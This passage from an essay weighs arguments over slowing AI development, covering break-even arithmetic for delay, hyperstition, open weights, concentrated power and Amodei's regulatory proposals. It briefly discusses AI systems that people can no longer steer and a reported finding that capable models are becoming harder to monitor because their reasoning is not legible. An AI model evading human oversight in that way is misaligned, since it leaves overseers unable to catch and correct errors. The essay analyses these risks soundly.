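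Most of Boeree's examples of escape from such traps involve many competitors holding back together. Argentina is an exception. She told Hear This Idea that it had an incentive to develop nuclear weapons but chose not to, accepting a short-term risk for long-term good. She also cited the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, in which 12 countries reserved the continent for peaceful science, and the fall in the world's nuclear weapons from a peak of 60,000 to around 12,000. By her account, the peak was ten times what it would have taken to destroy the world, so the fall is only mildly reassuring. The Montreal Protocol is more encouraging. Governments banned the CFC gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers went on competing but found ways to make refrigerators without the cheapest gas.

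## Catastrophe, concentrated power and the case for slowing down

Competitors have a reason to hold back together only if going fast is dangerous. Boeree thinks it may be. Introducing an episode with Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, Boeree asked what happens if people create beings smarter than themselves "and can no longer steer them". Pieced together from her episode notes, her case for caution runs:

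1. AI may come to exceed human abilities.
2. Nobody can yet show that people would be able to control it.
3. Some failures would be permanent.
4. So care is worth its cost.

The last step depends on how many people would die because of the delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 6 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 6 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold rises to 0.75 points.

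Those numbers are small, which is why someone with a fairly low p(doom) can still favour delay. But it would be terrible to lose 6 million lives to a delay that achieves nothing. A delay could also make things worse, and Verdon thinks slowing AI down would.

### Verdon's answers to the premises

Verdon largely accepts the first premise, since he expects fully synthetic minds to exist one day. He objects to picturing AI and people as opposing sides, because he expects many people to augment themselves with AI. Augmentation is reassuring only if the human keeps contributing. In chess, a strong player working with a computer could beat the computer alone for some years, but today the human mostly hinders the computer.

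He answers the second premise by saying that customers will keep the systems that behave well, so control should improve with use. An accelerationist could add that nobody proved aeroplanes safe before flying them. But crash investigators can examine the wreckage to find out what went wrong, and AI may be getting harder to inspect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that people are finding the most capable models harder to oversee. One reason is that these models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out reasoning that a person could read.

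This supports Boeree more than Verdon. Trial and error works only if somebody notices the errors, and the institute's findings suggest that errors are getting harder to notice just as they could become more serious. The findings don't show that a catastrophe is near, because a model can be opaque and still do what its users want.

In September 2023, six months after GPT-4's release, Shapira's debate with Verdon and other e/acc supporters centred on whether AI could fail permanently. In his notes for Doom Debates, Shapira mocks the rule that faster technology is always best, but the rule has a serious argument behind it. People have predicted disaster from many inventions, and humanity has survived.

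Suppose humanity has adopted 100 major technologies and survived them all. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a risk from a clean record, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success, which puts the chance that the next technology is fatal at 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent. To be worthwhile, a one-year delay would have to remove about a thirteenth of that risk if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, or about three quarters of it if AI would prevent them all.

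The record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to study a record that included human extinction. And it covers technologies such as railways and antibiotics, which could not make plans. Shapira's debate is useful mainly for showing how much depends on whether AI resembles these technologies. The burden of proof is on Shapira if it does, and on Verdon if AI is more like the arrival of a new and cleverer species.

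### Doubts about p(doom)

Verdon distrusts p(doom) altogether, and he has a point. A poker player like Boeree can learn to estimate odds well because she plays thousands of hands and finds out each time whether she was right. Nobody can practise estimating the odds of human extinction this way. A forecaster who says 10 per cent and one who says 40 per cent may never learn which of them was closer, so a figure like 17.5 per cent carries little information.

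But being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it smaller. It would be unwise to swallow a pill from an unlabelled bottle, even with no good way to calculate the chance that it is poisonous. Verdon's view that humans and AI will probably flourish together is also a forecast about an unprecedented future, made with the same lack of practice. Confident optimism is therefore no better justified than confident pessimism if ignorance is the objection.

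The break-even calculation avoids some of this difficulty because people only have to judge whether a particular delay would lower the risk by more than a fraction of a percentage point. They don't need an exact p(doom). Their judgement is still a guess, but they can examine what would happen during the delay. A year might be worth a lot if people spent it working on a promising method of control, but it would be worth almost nothing if everyone waited and then carried on as before.

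### Can predicting doom help to cause it?

Verdon's more unusual complaint about people who predict catastrophe is that their predictions are hyperstition, meaning that belief in them can make them come true. A sound bank, for example, can fail if enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. On this view, talk of AI doom is itself dangerous. The notes to Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024), an interview for a cryptocurrency podcast, give his opinion that doomers are "taking humanity in the worst possible direction".

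The charge needs a mechanism, because most predictions don't bring about what they describe. Predicting an asteroid strike has no effect on the asteroid, but predicting an AI disaster could help cause one in at least a few ways. Frightened voters might give a government powers that it then abuses. Models learn from human writing, so they might pick up patterns from stories about machines that rebel. Warnings that AI will be immensely powerful can also attract people who want that power. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and probably the best-known person predicting AI doom, had done more than anyone to speed up work on human-level AI, partly by getting Altman and others interested in it.

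That last route is embarrassing for the safety movement. Still, warnings often prevent what they warn about. The ban on CFCs, for example, followed chemists' warnings about the ozone layer. A prediction of doom can work like the chemists' warning or like the bank run, depending on how its audience responds. Believing that everything will be fine can also do damage if it persuades people to skip the precautions that would have made it true.

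Boeree took the idea seriously enough to spend about six and a half minutes on it in her first episode with Kokotajlo, under the heading "Hyperstition yay or nay?" Kokotajlo is known for detailed scenarios of AI going wrong, and the question is a fair one to put to him because a vivid scenario of an AI race could help to start one. But even if spreading a belief is harmful, that is not evidence that the belief is wrong.

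### Who gets to hold the power

Verdon considers concentrated power a greater danger than rogue AI, and he thinks safety rules lead towards it. If governments require licences, expensive tests or permission to train large models, he argues, only a few companies will be able to comply. Those companies and the governments that supervise them would then control the most powerful technology in the world, and everyone else would depend on whatever access they allowed. A government with that advantage could easily watch and manipulate its citizens, who would have no comparable tools to resist it.

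Verdon's remedy is to spread AI widely. In December 2024 the libertarian magazine Reason interviewed him under the headline *Should We Have a 'Second Amendment for AI'?* The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to keep and bear arms, and many of its defenders see an armed public as a check on tyranny. By analogy, people should be free to own and run powerful AI themselves. Open-source AI matters here because its developers publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without permission, and the developer can't switch it off.

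This is Verdon's best argument, and it doesn't depend on his physics. Governments have abused surveillance before, and a permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe by the safety movement's own definition. The risk of dictatorship also changes the calculation about delay. Suppose a delay lowers the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point but raises the risk of permanent dictatorship by 2. If permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction, the two effects cancel out, and the delay still causes 6 million deaths.

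The comparison with guns is less convincing because a rifle works on its own, while a model needs chips and electricity. Owning the same model doesn't make a citizen the state's equal if the citizen can run one copy and the state can run a million. Extropic hopes to sell much cheaper computing, which would narrow the gap in what people can afford to run, but the state could buy the cheap chips too.

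Boeree and her guests share much of this fear. Her 2024 episode with Hendrycks included a seven-minute chapter on the risks of centralisation, and in her notes she listed regulatory capture, where an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, among the dangers they discussed. In January 2026 she and the philosopher Will MacAskill talked about authoritarian lock-in and the danger of elites controlling AI. Kokotajlo runs wargames in which players act out the arrival of superintelligence, and according to Boeree's notes, many of them "end with one person taking over the world". The players are already worried about AI, so the games can't establish how likely that is, but they do show that some of the people Verdon calls doomers share his worry.

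They reply that a race can concentrate power even without regulation. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of money and hardware, and if AI starts to improve itself, a small lead could become a decisive one. A government with no rules to enforce would struggle to stop the winner from abusing that position. They also point out that distributing AI widely doesn't give people control over it if nobody knows how to control the systems.

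Openness can even lead to the crackdown that Verdon wants to avoid. In her notes to a March 2026 episode on free speech with Greg Lukianoff, Boeree observed that AI makes mass censorship and surveillance possible. It also gives violent people access to hazardous information, she noted, which increases the pressure on authorities to clamp down. After one serious attack with an open model, voters might accept much harsher controls than anyone is proposing now.

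### Publishing the plans for a fighter jet

Verdon and Connor Leahy argued about openness in *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), a three-hour debate released on 3 February. They spent over nine minutes on whether to publish the designs of the F-16, an American fighter jet, and another eight on whether technology favours attack or defence. The debate's longest chapter, at 36 minutes, was about institutions and regulation.

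The F-16 is a good test of the case for open source because few people think every government and militia should have the plans. Publishing them would still do less harm than one might expect, since a reader would also need the factories, engines, special alloys and years of pilot training. Published model weights are closer to the finished aircraft than to its plans, because someone who downloads them needs computers to run the model but doesn't have to repeat the training. However, an F-16 has hardly any peaceful uses, while the same AI model can help a doctor, a student and a burglar.

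Leahy and Verdon also discussed a hypothetical method for causing false vacuum collapse, a change in the nature of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If a cheap method existed, publishing it would be madness, whatever one thinks of governments. So openness has a limit even for its strongest supporters, which is the exception Shapira was looking for. Supporters can still disagree about whether any AI model is near that limit.

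A small calculation shows what the disagreement is about. If n people or groups hold a dangerous technology, and each independently has a chance q of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If ten governments and companies have the technology, and each has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one of them will is 9.6 per cent. If a million people have it, that chance rises to 63 per cent, even though each person has only a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it.

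Suppose the million can also defend themselves, because good AI helps them patch software, detect new diseases and catch criminals. If they stop 99 per cent of the attempts, the yearly risk falls to 1 per cent, which is much better than trusting the ten. The two risks are equal when they stop about 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real attackers copy one another instead of acting independently. But the example shows why Leahy and Verdon had to discuss attack and defence before they could settle anything about open source.

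### Buterin's alternative

The idea behind d/acc is that if so much depends on defence succeeding, it makes sense to improve defence first. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin explained that the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential, the last meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. He wants society to speed up the development of technologies such as air filtering, vaccines and secure software, which make attacks less effective without giving a central authority more control over people.

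This made Buterin's debate with Verdon in March 2026 different from the earlier ones. Both men like technology and distrust concentrated power. The notes from a16z crypto describe d/acc as accelerating more carefully to avoid concentration of power and loss of control. Verdon worries mainly about the first and Shapira mainly about the second, so Buterin could agree with half of each man's case. The remaining disagreement was over whether anyone can steer technology at all, and who would do it.

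That is a hard question for d/acc because many tools help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds software vulnerabilities helps engineers who want to fix them and attackers who want to exploit them. Defenders benefit if they get the tool a few months earlier, but then somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and that person gains some of the power that Buterin wants to disperse.

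Although Buterin favours decentralisation, his *d/acc: one year later* (2025) proposes preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly approval from several international bodies. The approval would cover every such chip or none, so officials couldn't easily use it to shut down one company and spare another. He presented this as a fallback in case legal liability proved too weak. The all-or-nothing rule answers part of Verdon's objection, but the people who controlled the approvals would still have extraordinary power.

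The host of the 2026 debate, a16z, is an investment firm with large interests in AI and cryptocurrency, and it leaned towards Verdon's side. Eddy Lazzarin of a16z moderated the debate. The page for the firm's 9 April rebroadcast, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), also lists an episode with him called *The Case Against an AI Pause*. The firm's leaning doesn't make the arguments in the debate any worse.

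### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

By November 2026, the argument about concentrated power applied to a specific proposal. In the essay announcing Anthropic's training delay, Amodei outlined legislation for frontier labs. The labs would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

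David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading company asks for rules in his own industry. When such rules protect large firms, they usually do so through fixed costs. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion, but half the budget of one that spends $40 million.

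But a motive for regulatory capture doesn't prove that a particular rule would cause it, and the parts of this plan would have different effects. A law confined to frontier labs would exempt small companies, at least until they tried to catch up. The waiting period would apply to whichever lab had just made a big advance, so it could give rivals time to close the gap. Outside testers and resident evaluators would let people other than a company's executives see what it was building, which ought to appeal to someone who fears secretive power.

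Blocking training is the part that best fits Verdon's fears. A government could use that power to stop a reckless project, or to punish a company that had annoyed the president. Much would depend on details such as whether officials had to publish their evidence and whether a company could appeal to a court, so we can't judge how the power would be used from Sacks's phrase or Amodei's good intentions.

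### Boeree's anti-debate

Boeree brought a similar dispute to her own podcast in April 2026, with Ball and Kokotajlo. She asked them whether government should step in to regulate advanced AI or leave it to "the market and tech CEOs". Verdon might reject both options. He wants markets, but a market run by a handful of chief executives is close to what he fears, and neither option clearly includes models that people own and run themselves. The episode began with a quarrel between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which shows that large companies and governments don't always unite in the way he warns about.

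The two guests spent about 30 minutes arguing in the usual way and about 41 on the more cooperative stages that followed. That split suits this subject, because in an ordinary debate Verdon can talk about tyranny while his opponent talks about extinction, and both can leave feeling that they won. In a steelmanning round, Verdon would have to explain why a mistake with AI might be irreversible, and Leahy or Shapira would have to explain how a safety agency could become an instrument of control.

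But Ball and Kokotajlo were a fairly easy pair to start with. In October 2024 they had written an article together for *Time* on how to make AI companies more transparent, so they already knew they could agree on something.
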